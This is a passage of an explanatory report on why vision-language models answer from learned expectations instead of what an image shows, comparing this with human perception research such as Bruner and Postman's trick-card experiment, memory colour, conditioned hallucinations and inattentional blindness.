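# When learned expectations override evidence in multimodal models

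## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read scanned documents, describe photographs and answer questions about pictures. VLMs learn a lot of general knowledge in training, which usually helps but sometimes overrides what the picture shows. If a photograph of a dog is edited to give it five legs, a VLM asked to count the legs will often answer "four". In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built pictures of this kind and asked VLMs neutrally worded questions about them, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

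People make similar-looking mistakes. A proofreader can read past a misspelt word because they expect the correct spelling. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the parallel with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who described perception as inference from the senses under prior beliefs. Is a VLM that answers "four" doing something like a person who sees what they expect to see?

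If a person answers "four" when asked how many legs a dog with an extra leg has, we can't tell why from the answer alone. The dog may have looked four-legged to them, they may not have counted, or they may have noticed the extra leg but thought the question was about dogs in general. In a VLM, the corresponding errors would arise at different stages between the input pixels and the output word.

A counterfactual image is one altered so that the correct answer contradicts common knowledge. The visual answer is the one the image supports ("five" for the five-legged dog), and the prior answer is the one common knowledge supports ("four").

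### From pixels to image tokens

Most VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a large language model.

The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. Doubling the image's width and height gives 1,024. The encoder is usually a transformer, a neural network whose layers let the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch on a dog's paw comes to include some information about the body above it. No single patch shows how many legs the dog has, so the network has to combine information from several patches, in the encoder or later.

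The visual information an encoder keeps depends on how it was trained. Li and colleagues note that VLMs typically use encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Learning to match images to captions rewards features that distinguish a dog from a cat, but it rewards features that distinguish four legs from five only to the extent that captions mention the number of legs, which captions of dogs presumably seldom do.

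The projector then converts the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can process. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one image token, a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. This turns 256 patches into 64 image tokens. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them directly to the first three layers of the language model, which provides a second route for lower-level visual detail.

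The Qwen Team started with an existing language model and an existing encoder. They froze both and trained only the network connecting them, on about 67 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together. The language model had therefore learned a great deal about dogs from text before it received any image tokens.

Brown and colleagues describe two other ways to build VLMs. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch alongside the language model, while encoder-free models pass the patches into the language model through a simple linear map. Because an encoder-free model has no separate visual part, a mistake about legs can't be attributed to one.

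### From image tokens to the next word

The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, and each also becomes a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream. This is a running total, one vector per position in the sequence. Every layer reads from the total, computes something, and adds the result back in. Each layer contains two kinds of machinery:

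- Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, transforms their vectors, and adds the weighted sum to the running total. In this way a head at the end of the question can bring in information from the image tokens that cover the dog's legs.
- MLP sublayers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward blocks) work on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present them as a kind of key-value memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the running total, and the stronger the response, the more of a stored vector it adds. A pattern like "dog, number of legs" could in this way add a push towards "four".

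Attention heads carry information from the question as well as from the image, and MLP sublayers transform whatever is in the residual stream, including visual information. The work therefore doesn't divide neatly into attention heads processing the image and MLP sublayers recalling learned knowledge.

The last position has a special role. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, each position in a standard language model can draw only on earlier ones, so the last position alone has access to the whole input, and its vector determines the next token. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

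P(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

The system then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs again. *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle of scoring and picking, repeated until the answer is complete. So if a model writes out some reasoning before it answers, an early sentence such as "dogs have four legs" becomes part of the input for everything after it.

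Suppose the two candidate answers are the single tokens "five" and "four". When one probability is divided by the other, the sum over the vocabulary cancels. What remains is

log [P(five) / P(four)] = logit(five) − logit(four)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of "five" against "four", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the logit difference to measure a model's confidence in one answer over another.

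Log-odds also spread out values near certainty, where probabilities are close together. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a paper on competing objectives in the language model Llama-2, gives the example of raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999%. This is a change of less than one percentage point, but it requires an increase of 9.22 in the token's logit. A model may well expect a dog to have four legs with a probability in that range.

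Every head and MLP sublayer adds to the same running total, and the unembedding is linear. Ferrando and colleagues show that each logit is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each component and one from the original token vector, if a normalising step is treated as a fixed scaling. A researcher can use this to calculate how much a particular head contributed to the logit for "five". The components still depend on each other, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

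### Where the expectation comes from

A learned expectation, or prior, is the answer a model or person would give from past experience, before weighing the present evidence. A VLM can acquire one in at least three ways.

The wording of a prompt can lead a model to an answer that the image doesn't support. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the color of the chair?", asked about a picture with no chair. The question presupposes a chair, and a model may go along and name a colour. Wording can also mislead by association. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fill-in-the-blank sentence about women playing something on a beach. The words suggest volleyball, but in the picture the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. To measure the influence of the words, Fang and colleagues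 run the model without the image and divide the probability of its guess by the combined probability of the guess and the correct word. If the guess is 20 times as likely as the correct word, the score is 20/21, or about 0.95.

A language model can learn from text that dogs have four legs, without processing any images. Vo and colleagues point out that such models memorise a lot of visual knowledge this way, including the number of stripes on the US flag. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) studies how training on text produces these visual priors.

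Some expectations come from regularities in images. Huang and colleagues argue that encoders overemphasise visual patterns that were frequent in their training data and can produce representations of common objects even when the input is meaningless noise. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes common poses and layouts among these regularities. An upside-down object or an unusual arrangement can therefore conflict with an expectation that nobody put into words.

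An expectation can be learned from one source and triggered by another. *HalLoc* (2025) classifies errors by trigger. An error comes from a language prior if the question alone makes the wrong answer more probable than the right one, from an image prior if the image alone does, and from a combined prior if it takes both. In the dog example, the model may have learned from text that dogs have four legs, but the question refers only to "this animal", so only recognizing the dog in the picture can trigger that expectation. A test that removes the image will therefore catch the beach sentence but can miss the dog example. In this report, "language prior" covers both expectations learned from text and those triggered by the wording of a question.

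### Weighing the expectation against the image

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move an expectation. In log-odds it is a simple addition:

log [P(five | image) / P(four | image)] = log [P(five) / P(four)] + log [P(image | five) / P(image | four)]

The first term on the right is the expectation. For the dog, it is the log-odds of five legs against four once the observer has recognised a dog but has not examined the legs. The second term is the evidence. It is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable this view of the legs would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four.

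For example, if the expectation favours four legs by 20 to 1 and the image favours five by 100 to 1, their natural logarithms are −3.0 and +4.6, with positive values supporting five. The sum is +1.6, which means odds of 5 to 1 in favour of five, or a probability of about 83%.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, apply this arithmetic to VLMs that receive a text passage and an image that conflict. They add a weight by which the model multiplies each piece of evidence before adding it to the expectation. At a weight of 1, the image moves the log-odds by its full amount. At a weight of one half, the dog's +4.6 shrinks to +2.3, or odds of 10 to 1. Adding this to the expectation now gives −0.7, which is odds of 2 to 1 in favor of "four".

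Adding up several pieces of evidence also requires the pieces to be independent given the answer, an assumption Barua and colleagues state explicitly. Two photographs of the dog from the same angle would fail this condition because the second repeats most of what the first contains, so adding both at full strength would count the evidence from the same leg twice.

Halving the weight is only one way to get the wrong answer:

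| Case | Expectation, for four | Image, for five | Weight on image | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1 | five, by 5 to 1 |
| Weak evidence | 20 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 | four, by 2 to 1 |
| Strong expectation | 200 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1 | four, by 2 to 1 |
| Underweighted evidence | 20 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1/2 | four, by 2 to 1 |

The three faulty cases need different repairs, but they produce the same word with the same confidence. The answer to one question about one picture is therefore not enough to tell them apart.

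The evidence about the legs is weak if the image shows them poorly, or if the encoder or projector loses the information. A sharper image or a better encoder should help. The evidence can also be wrong. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines errors about attributes such as colour and material in which the visual signal itself favours the false answer. Adjusting the expectation would not fix the cause of these errors.

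A strong expectation is harder to call a fault. Among ordinary photographs, dogs with five legs are far rarer than one in 200, so an observer who expects four legs by 10,000 to 1 will be right nearly every time. This expectation causes errors when odd pictures are common, as in a test made of counterfactual images. Even then, a clear view should outweigh it. A plainly visible fifth leg should favor five legs over four by much more than 100 to 1, so if a model still answers "four" to a sharp picture, the strength of the expectation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

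Underweighted evidence means that the information reached the language model in good condition but counted for too little. Strength and weight enter the sum only as a product, so evidence of 100 to 1 at half weight has the same effect as evidence of 10 to 1 at full weight. To separate the two, Barua and colleagues measure how far the image moves the answer when there is no competing passage, and compare that with its effect when the passage is present. This comparison is harder to make for the dog, because the picture that shows the legs also triggers the expectation. The alternative is to look for the evidence inside the model.

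Encoding is the presence of information about the image in the model's internal activations (the vectors it computes while processing the input), whether or not that information affects the answer. Arbitration is the later processing that determines whether the model outputs the visual answer or the prior answer. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish perception failure, where the evidence has degraded before an answer forms, from utilisation failure, where the evidence is present but the model does not use it reliably.

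A model could resolve a conflict between expectation and evidence by relying on one or the other, rather than by taking a weighted sum of both. Wang and colleagues describe two routes to a leg count. A model can recognise the animal and recall the usual number, or it can find the legs and count them. On an ordinary dog, both routes give the same answer. If a model used recall for two in three five-legged dogs and counting for the rest, and recall always gave "four" while counting always gave "five", it would answer "four" twice as often as "five" without ever combining the evidence.

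A fourth possibility is that the model forms the right answer but reports it wrongly. This can happen through random choice of the next token. If "five" is ahead by 5 to 1, a model that draws at random between the two will still print "four" about one time in six. The model may also treat the question as one about dogs in general, or follow an instruction to answer from common knowledge. Fang and colleagues note that a model can build a correct internal representation without turning it into a correct prediction, which fits both underweighted evidence and misreporting. In misreporting, "five" already outweighed "four" when something else determined the wording. We can ask a person whether this happened, but a VLM has no obvious layer at which the answer is complete and only the reporting remains. A claim that it "had" the answer "five" therefore needs independent support, such as activations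 that favour "five" partway through the network or a correct reply when the question is put another way.

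## How expectation changes what people see and report

When we ask a person whether they noticed the dog's fifth leg, their answer depends on what they saw and on how sure they need to be before they say "yes". Psychologists have been trying to separate these two factors for decades. They agree that expectation changes what people report, but disagree about whether it also changes what people see and how the brain would do this. These disagreements also affect any comparison between VLMs and people.

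### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its input and correcting the predictions with weighted errors. It builds on Helmholtz's idea that perception is a form of inference. Most versions treat the visual system as a hierarchy, in which early areas respond to simple features such as edges and colours and later areas respond to whole objects. Suppose a person looks at a banana that someone has painted grey. On this theory, perception goes through four steps:

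1. Later areas respond to the banana shape and send earlier areas a prediction that the surface is yellow.
2. Earlier areas compare the prediction with the signal from the eyes. The mismatch between yellow and grey is the prediction error.
3. The brain weights the error by its precision, which is how reliable the brain expects the signal to be. The same error counts for more in daylight than at dusk.
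4. The weighted error passes back up and changes the prediction. The cycle repeats until little error remains.

The arithmetic is simple when the expectation and the observation are both Gaussian, meaning that each is a bell-shaped curve around a best guess. Precision is then 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

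estimate = (expectation's precision × expected value + observation's precision × observed value) / (sum of the two precisions)

The same formula can be written as a correction for error:

estimate = expected value + K × (observed value − expected value)

Here K is the observation's share of the total precision.

For example, suppose yellowness runs from 0 for grey to 60 for a ripe banana. The person expects 60, with a standard deviation of 20, which gives a precision of 1/400, or 0.0025. In good light the eyes register 0 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a precision of 0.04. K is then 0.04/0.0425, or about 0.94, and the estimate is 3.5, so the banana should look almost grey. In poor light the standard deviation of the observation might rise to 20. K is then one half and the estimate is 30, halfway between grey and ripe yellow.

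*Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli* describes a general pattern in which people rely more on what they already expect as their senses become less informative. This is sensible unless the brain misjudges how precise the senses or the expectations are. Treating a clear view as a poor one, for instance, would have the same effect as the underweighted evidence in the dog example.

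Averaging expectation with evidence also requires a possible value in between. A surface can be slightly yellow, but a dog can't have four and a half legs, so when expectation and evidence disagree about the number of legs, the answer has to be one or the other.

### Looking for prediction errors in the brain

People could behave as this arithmetic predicts even if their brains don't pass errors up a hierarchy. De Lange, Heilbron and Kok noted in *How Do Expectations Shape Perception?* (2018) that there are many ways to carry out the computation. Testing for this mechanism therefore requires measurements of the brain.

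If some neurons signal prediction errors, they should respond less when a stimulus matches what a person expects. Researchers call this expectation suppression. Several studies have found it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. But *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli* reports it only when people attended to the stimuli, and *Expectation Suppression in Early Visual Cortex Depends on Task Set* (St. John-Saaltink, Utzerath and colleagues, 2015) found that it varied with the task people were doing.

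It is also unclear what the fMRI studies measured. Most compare expected stimuli with surprising ones, and a difference could mean that expected stimuli evoke less activity or that surprising ones evoke more. In *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials*, den Ouden, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier work that surprise accounts for the difference. Surprise also widens the pupils, which can affect the fMRI signal. According to *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning*, studies have also confused expectation with repetition, because neurons respond less to a stimulus that has just appeared, whether or not it was expected.

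Den Ouden and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They taught 48 people that coloured rings predicted whether a striped disc would be horizontal or vertical. Depending on the ring, a given orientation had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of appearing, with 50% as the neutral baseline. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG), which follows neural activity more directly than fMRI does. The size of the brain's response to the stripes did not depend on how expected they were. A classifier trained to read the orientation from the recordings did better when that orientation had a 10% chance of appearing than when it had a 90% chance, but there was no substantial difference between any of the other conditions.

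*Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing sensory expectations* (Hu, Tran and Rideaux, 2025) reports a similar result with 51 people. A pair of white lines correctly predicted the angle of a faint bow-tie shape on 75% of trials, and people then rotated a bar to reproduce the angle. A false prediction changed neither the size of the brain's response nor how accurately the researchers could decode the angle from it. But when Hu and colleagues separated random guesses from genuine attempts, they found that people guessed more often after a false prediction and were just as precise when they did not guess. Expectation changed how often people had a usable answer, but did not blend the predicted angle into the angle they reported.

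These null results are evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which every fulfilled expectation measurably reduces activity in the visual system. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that expectations shape perception. Hu and colleagues did not tell participants about the link between the lines and the shape, and participants' pupils did not widen when the prediction failed, so the expectation may never have formed. Den Ouden and colleagues told participants the probabilities but gave them only one session to learn them. They note that researchers have found effects of expectation in monkeys after weeks of training. An expectation learned over a lifetime, such as that dogs have four legs, may work differently from one about coloured rings learned in an hour.

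Researchers who do find effects disagree about their direction. Some propose that expectation suppresses neurons tuned to other stimuli, so the expected stimulus stands out more clearly in brain activity (sharpening). Others propose that it suppresses neurons tuned to the expected stimulus, so surprising stimuli stand out more (dampening). *Action sharpens sensory representations of expected outcomes* found that classifiers could more easily identify visual events from brain activity when the events matched an action the person was performing, which supports sharpening. *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* supports dampening, but says that no single fMRI measure can reliably distinguish the two. It also says there is no direct evidence for separate populations of prediction neurons and error neurons, which many versions of predictive processing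 assume.

Press, Kok and Yon, in *The Perceptual Prediction Paradox*, try to reconcile the two. They accept that favouring the expected makes perception more accurate on average, because likely things are usually there. But expected events provide little new information, so there is also a reason to perceive them less strongly, as seems to happen when people try to tickle themselves. Press and colleagues propose that perception first favours what is likely, then gives extra processing to anything surprising enough. They cite an experiment in which expected events looked more intense than unexpected ones 50 milliseconds after they appeared, but less intense by 200 milliseconds.

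They measure surprise with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far the evidence has moved a belief. For the grey banana it is about 4.9 in good light and 1.2 in poor light (in natural-log units). A clear view should therefore trigger the second process, while a glimpse at dusk might not. If this is right, a plainly visible fifth leg should draw a person's attention. The timing is still uncertain. Hu and colleagues looked for a change from sharper to weaker coding of expected stimuli over the course of a trial and did not find one.

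### Trick playing cards

In the best-known experiment on expectation and perception, Bruner and Postman (1949, *On the Perception of Incongruity*) showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each student saw five cards, including between one and four trick cards, one at a time in a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a precisely timed fraction of a second. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

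On average, students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards at 114. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still could not recognise about a tenth of the trick cards after one second.

In the most common kind of wrong answer, which Bruner and Postman called dominance, students reported the trick card as a normal one. A student shown a red six of spades would confidently call it "the six of spades" or "the six of hearts". All but one of the students did this at least once. One student gave the same wrong answer to the black three of hearts 44 times in a row.

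Students also reported compromises at some exposures, such as a purple six of spades or a black card lit by red light. Half the students did this with red trick cards, but only 15% reported compromise colours for ordinary red cards. Bruner and Postman had recoloured both kinds with the same poster paint, so its imperfect match to real playing-card red probably doesn't explain the compromises by itself. The students seem to have reported a colour between the one they expected and the one they were shown, roughly as a precision-weighted average would predict. There is nothing in between two suits, which may be why the other errors were all-or-nothing.

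Sixteen students became confused at exposures long enough for them to read a normal card. One said they were no longer sure what a spade looked like. This confusion never occurred with normal cards.

Before they could identify the card, six students complained that its symbols were upside down. They were calling black hearts "spades", or red spades "hearts", and on a real card the hearts in the top row point down while the spades point up. They kept giving the wrong answer even after noticing a detail that contradicted it. Four of them eventually named the card correctly, but two never did.

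Students recognised trick cards much faster after seeing others. When a trick card was the first card of the session, they needed 360 milliseconds on average to recognise it. After one earlier trick card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84. Practice with the equipment could explain some of this improvement, and Bruner and Postman admit that their design does not fully separate practice from a changed expectation, because the order of the cards and the students' experience varied together. But they point out that students who had seen only normal cards beforehand needed 420 milliseconds, so practice alone did not help.

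Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect. Their experiment became famous partly because Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, used it to illustrate how scientists overlook anomalies. Horner and Tung revisited it in 2011 in *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn*. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *On the Perception of Incongruity*, classes their outcome as mixed and quotes their conclusion that the findings are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

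Students could be slow to recognise trick cards without resisting the evidence. Suppose evidence builds up steadily while a card is visible, and a student names the card once its odds are high enough. A black heart starts with much lower odds than a black spade, so it needs more evidence, and therefore a longer exposure, even if the student weighs all the evidence fairly. Seeing a few trick cards raises those starting odds and shortens the exposure needed. The 1949 thresholds fit this explanation as well as they fit resistance. Repeating the same wrong answer at exposures close to a full second is harder to explain this way, because the evidence against it should have been overwhelming by then.

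Bruner and Postman asked the students to report everything they saw or thought they saw, so it is also unclear how much the students saw and how much they filled in. If a student made out only the outline of a spade in 10 milliseconds, "black" was a sensible guess, whatever colour the card looked.

### Grey bananas and unplayed tones

Experiments on memory colour try to measure appearance more directly by having people adjust a colour instead of naming it. In *Memory modulates color appearance* (2006), Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues asked people to adjust images of natural fruits on a screen until each fruit looked grey. People generally overshot to a colour slightly opposite the fruit's usual one, so a banana looked grey to them when it was a little blue. *The memory-color effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that a truly grey banana looks faintly yellow, so people have to add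 some blue to cancel the yellow.

According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people had no such difficulty with plain spots of light, so the equipment was not the cause. They also said a banana looked slightly yellow when it exactly matched the grey background. The calculation for a banana in good light produces this kind of small shift.

Bruner and Postman cite a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Karl Duncker, who placed a leaf and a donkey made of the same green felt under hidden red light. People matched each one's colour on a spinning wheel with green, orange and white sectors. They needed a 60-degree green sector to match the leaf but only a 39-degree one to match the donkey.

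Valenti and Firestone (2019) tested a further consequence of memory colour. If a grey banana looks yellowish and a bluish banana looks grey, then a grey disc should look the same colour as the bluish banana, and someone asked to pick the odd colour out of the three should choose the grey banana. People's choices did not match this prediction. That suggests the adjustment task may measure something other than appearance. Someone who knows that bananas are yellow might keep adding blue until they feel certain that no yellow is left, even if the banana already looked grey to them.

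The issue remains open. *Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous*, a conference abstract, calls the memory colour effect "extremely controversial". The researchers looked for a less disputable example using a new version of the effect and, as the title indicates, found that knowledge influenced perception when the input was ambiguous. This fits precision weighting, which predicts that an expectation has the most influence when the evidence is weak.

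At the extreme, people report a stimulus that isn't there. Experimenters can induce this by repeatedly pairing two stimuli, such as a light and a sound, and then presenting one without the other. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* traces this method to the psychologist Douglas Ellson in the 1940s.

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, used this method to study people who hear voices. They split both voice-hearers and non-voice-hearers by whether they were seeking psychiatric treatment, which gave four groups and separated hearing voices from being ill. *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the task. The experimenters first measure each person's hearing threshold. The person then completes 12 blocks of 30 trials. In each trial,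 a checkerboard appears on a screen, either with a tone at 75%, 50% or 25% of the person's detection threshold or with no tone. The person presses a button to say whether they heard a tone, and holds it down longer if they are more confident. The share of trials without a tone rises from block to block, so the checkerboard becomes a less reliable sign of a tone.

In a study by Powers and colleagues, all participants confidently reported hearing some tones that had not been played, but people with a history of hallucinations did so much more often. Voice-hearers were more susceptible whether or not they were seeking treatment. After fitting a model of perception to the responses, Powers and colleagues concluded that voice-hearers gave too much weight to their expectations relative to the sound. The review *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* describes a similar result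 in people at high risk of psychosis.

The explanation is less certain in more recent work. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* notes some evidence that people prone to hallucinations may expect to hear speech in any noisy signal, and may not be especially sensitive to expectations that an experimenter has just taught them. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* tested the strong-expectation idea in a computational model by making beliefs slow to change, but these versions of the model did not meet the study's criteria for a promising mechanism. Starting the model with a bias towards hearing signals also failed, because the bias wore off when the model learned normally, whereas patients' bias persists in experiments.

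A false report of a tone is also hard to interpret, because the person may have heard something or may have been more willing to press the button when unsure.

### Percept or judgment?

In *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016), the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that experiments claiming to show an effect of knowledge on perception had usually measured an effect on something else, such as judgment, memory or where people directed their attention. The journal published many replies alongside the article. The two sides still disagree, and Vetter, Badde and colleagues review the evidence from the opposing side in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses* (2024).

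People who believe that knowledge does not affect perception often cite the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and knows they are equal.

Vetter and colleagues reply that this shows only that one piece of knowledge fails to change one experience. The illusion may itself come from learning. People who grow up among rectangular buildings learn how corners and edges relate to length, and the arrowheads may trigger these associations. On this view, a slowly learned expectation overrides a recently learned fact. In *The predictive brain as a stubborn scientist*, Yon, de Lange and Press describe predictive coding models in which some predictions similarly resist revision.

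Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If recognising an object counts as perception, then an effect of recognition on colour occurs entirely within perception and is not evidence about whether knowledge affects perception. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that many learned expectations are hard to classify. For example, an assumption that most lines are horizontal or vertical influences how people see tilted lines, though few could state it. For a comparison with VLMs, whether an expectation counts as knowledge matters less than whether it changes the visual information or only the answer, which can be tested.

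### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory provides a way to test how expectation changes what people see and report. It assumes that every trial gives an observer some amount of internal evidence, which varies randomly. The evidence is higher on average when a signal is present, but the distributions with and without a signal overlap. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

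Two rates summarise the observer's behaviour. The hit rate H is how often they say "yes" when the signal is present, and the false alarm rate FA is how often they say "yes" when it is absent. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a Gaussian curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

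Sensitivity is the distance between the signal and noise distributions. It is zero for an observer who can't tell signal from noise, however often they say "yes". The criterion is zero for an observer with no preference for either answer, positive for one who leans towards "no" and negative for one who leans towards "yes".

Vetter and colleagues use sensitivity (d') to answer the objection about judgment. Several studies have found that knowledge raises d', which would stay the same if knowledge only made people more inclined to say "yes", because hits and false alarms would rise together. Some of these studies used two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to patches of pure black and white that look meaningless until the viewer has seen the original. After seeing the original, people become better at detecting edges in the two-tone version, even when the picture is irrelevant to their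 task. Hearing a relevant word also makes people better at detecting a picture hidden behind visual noise.

Vetter and colleagues add evidence that doesn't depend on what people say they see. Pupils shrink more for a picture with the sun in it than for an equally bright picture with the moon in it. Activity in the primary visual cortex differs depending on whether people categorize the same animal picture as "dog" or "mammal".

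This is good evidence that knowledge can affect early visual processing. But most of the sensitivity studies show that accurate knowledge helps people see what is really there. Expectation causes the wrong answers about a trick card or a five-legged dog, and a rise in d' for hidden pictures does not show how it does so.

Experience can also change without changing sensitivity. Vetter and colleagues give the example of textures that all come to feel slightly rougher. The person is no better or worse at telling them apart, so d' stays the same. The change would show up in c, where it looks like a change in willingness to report.

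In fact, a change in c is what Bayes' rule predicts when only the expectation changes. If the two evidence distributions are Gaussian and equally wide, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the ideal criterion is

c = −log(odds that a signal is present) / d'

With even odds, the criterion c is 0. If a signal is present on only one trial in five, the odds are 1 to 4, and an observer with a d' of 2 should set c at about 0.7. Someone who expects a tone should lower their criterion, and will then report more tones when none was played. The formula doesn't show whether the person hears those tones. Vetter and colleagues suggest also looking at reaction times and confidence, since a change in experience should affect both, while a change in response bias should barely affect reaction times. By this test, the confident reports of unplayed tones suggest a change in experience, though a confidence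 rating is also a report.

### Objects that people say they did not notice

Researchers can apply the same tools to people who deny seeing something that was in front of them, which is called inattentional blindness. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports results from the classic experiments. When Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen asked people to count basketball passes in a film, 79% failed to notice a woman with an umbrella walking through the scene. In a later version by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, 46% missed the intruder, who was either a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit.

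Many researchers have concluded that these people did not see the intruder. That conclusion is based on answers to questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" People who saw something might still say "no" because they doubt that it counted as unusual or worry that they would have to describe it.

In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this in five experiments with about 25,000 people in total. In the first three, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the last trial a coloured line appeared for a fifth of a second. In the other two, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges of a display, and an extra shape crossed the display for five seconds. Everyone then answered the usual yes/no question and, even if they said "no", had to choose between two options, such as whether the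 line had been on the left or the right.

Nartker and colleagues needed a large number of people because an object is unexpected only the first time someone sees it. Each person contributed a single critical trial, which is far too little to calculate an individual's sensitivity, so the researchers pooled the answers and analysed them as if they came from one observer, a "super subject".

In the first experiment, 28.6% of people said they had noticed nothing unusual. Of these, 63.6% then picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows the sensitivity of people who said "no" in each experiment.

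| Experiment | Unexpected object | Question | d' of people who said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red line | Which side? | 0.51 |
| 2 | Red or blue line | Which colour? | 0.38 |
| 3 | Red line (only people highly confident in their "no") | Which side? | 0.34 |
| 4 | Black or white shape | Colour / shape / side | 0.82 / 0.21 / 0.07 |
| 5 | Orange or green shape | Colour / shape / side | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.03 |

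All the values are reliably above zero except the two for the side of a moving shape. The colour result in the fourth experiment is probably too high. People were tracking black or white squares, and were much more likely to miss a shape of the other colour. If they realised this, they could have guessed the colour from having noticed nothing. The fifth experiment avoided this by using colours that matched none of the squares, and d' for colour fell to 0.12.

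Nartker and colleagues also measured how reluctant people were to say "yes". In three experiments, they asked some people whether they had noticed anything when no extra object had appeared. In the fifth experiment, 71% of people who had been shown an object said "yes", compared with about 7% of those who had not. The z-scores for these rates are 0.55 and −1.45, giving a sensitivity (d') of 2.01 and a criterion (c) of 0.45. The criterion was also positive in the other two experiments, at 0.31 and 0.85, so people as a group leaned towards saying they had noticed nothing.

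Expectation alone could produce this bias. With a d' of 2.01, a c of 0.45 is ideal for an observer who thinks an unexpected object has about a 29% chance of appearing. Three quarters of participants were shown one, but they had no way of knowing that proportion. People who wanted to avoid embarrassment would also set a high criterion, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

The sensitivities are small. For an observer with no preference between the two colours, a d' of 0.12 means choosing correctly about 52% of the time. A group would get the same score if one person in twenty knew the colour and the rest guessed. The pooled figures therefore can't show whether most people who said "no" had a faint impression of the object or a few had a clear one. The third experiment was meant to address this. It showed that the effect did not come only from people who were unsure of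 their "no", but a few of the confident people could still have accounted for it.

A wrong answer to the follow-up question also doesn't prove that a person saw nothing. They may have noticed the line's angle but not its colour, or forgotten the colour before the question came. Others may have missed the object for ordinary reasons such as blinking. In an earlier paper, *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) distinguish six senses in which someone can fail to see, with everyday examples such as keys on a cluttered desk and a repeated word in a carefully proofread email.

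## Tests with images that contradict common knowledge

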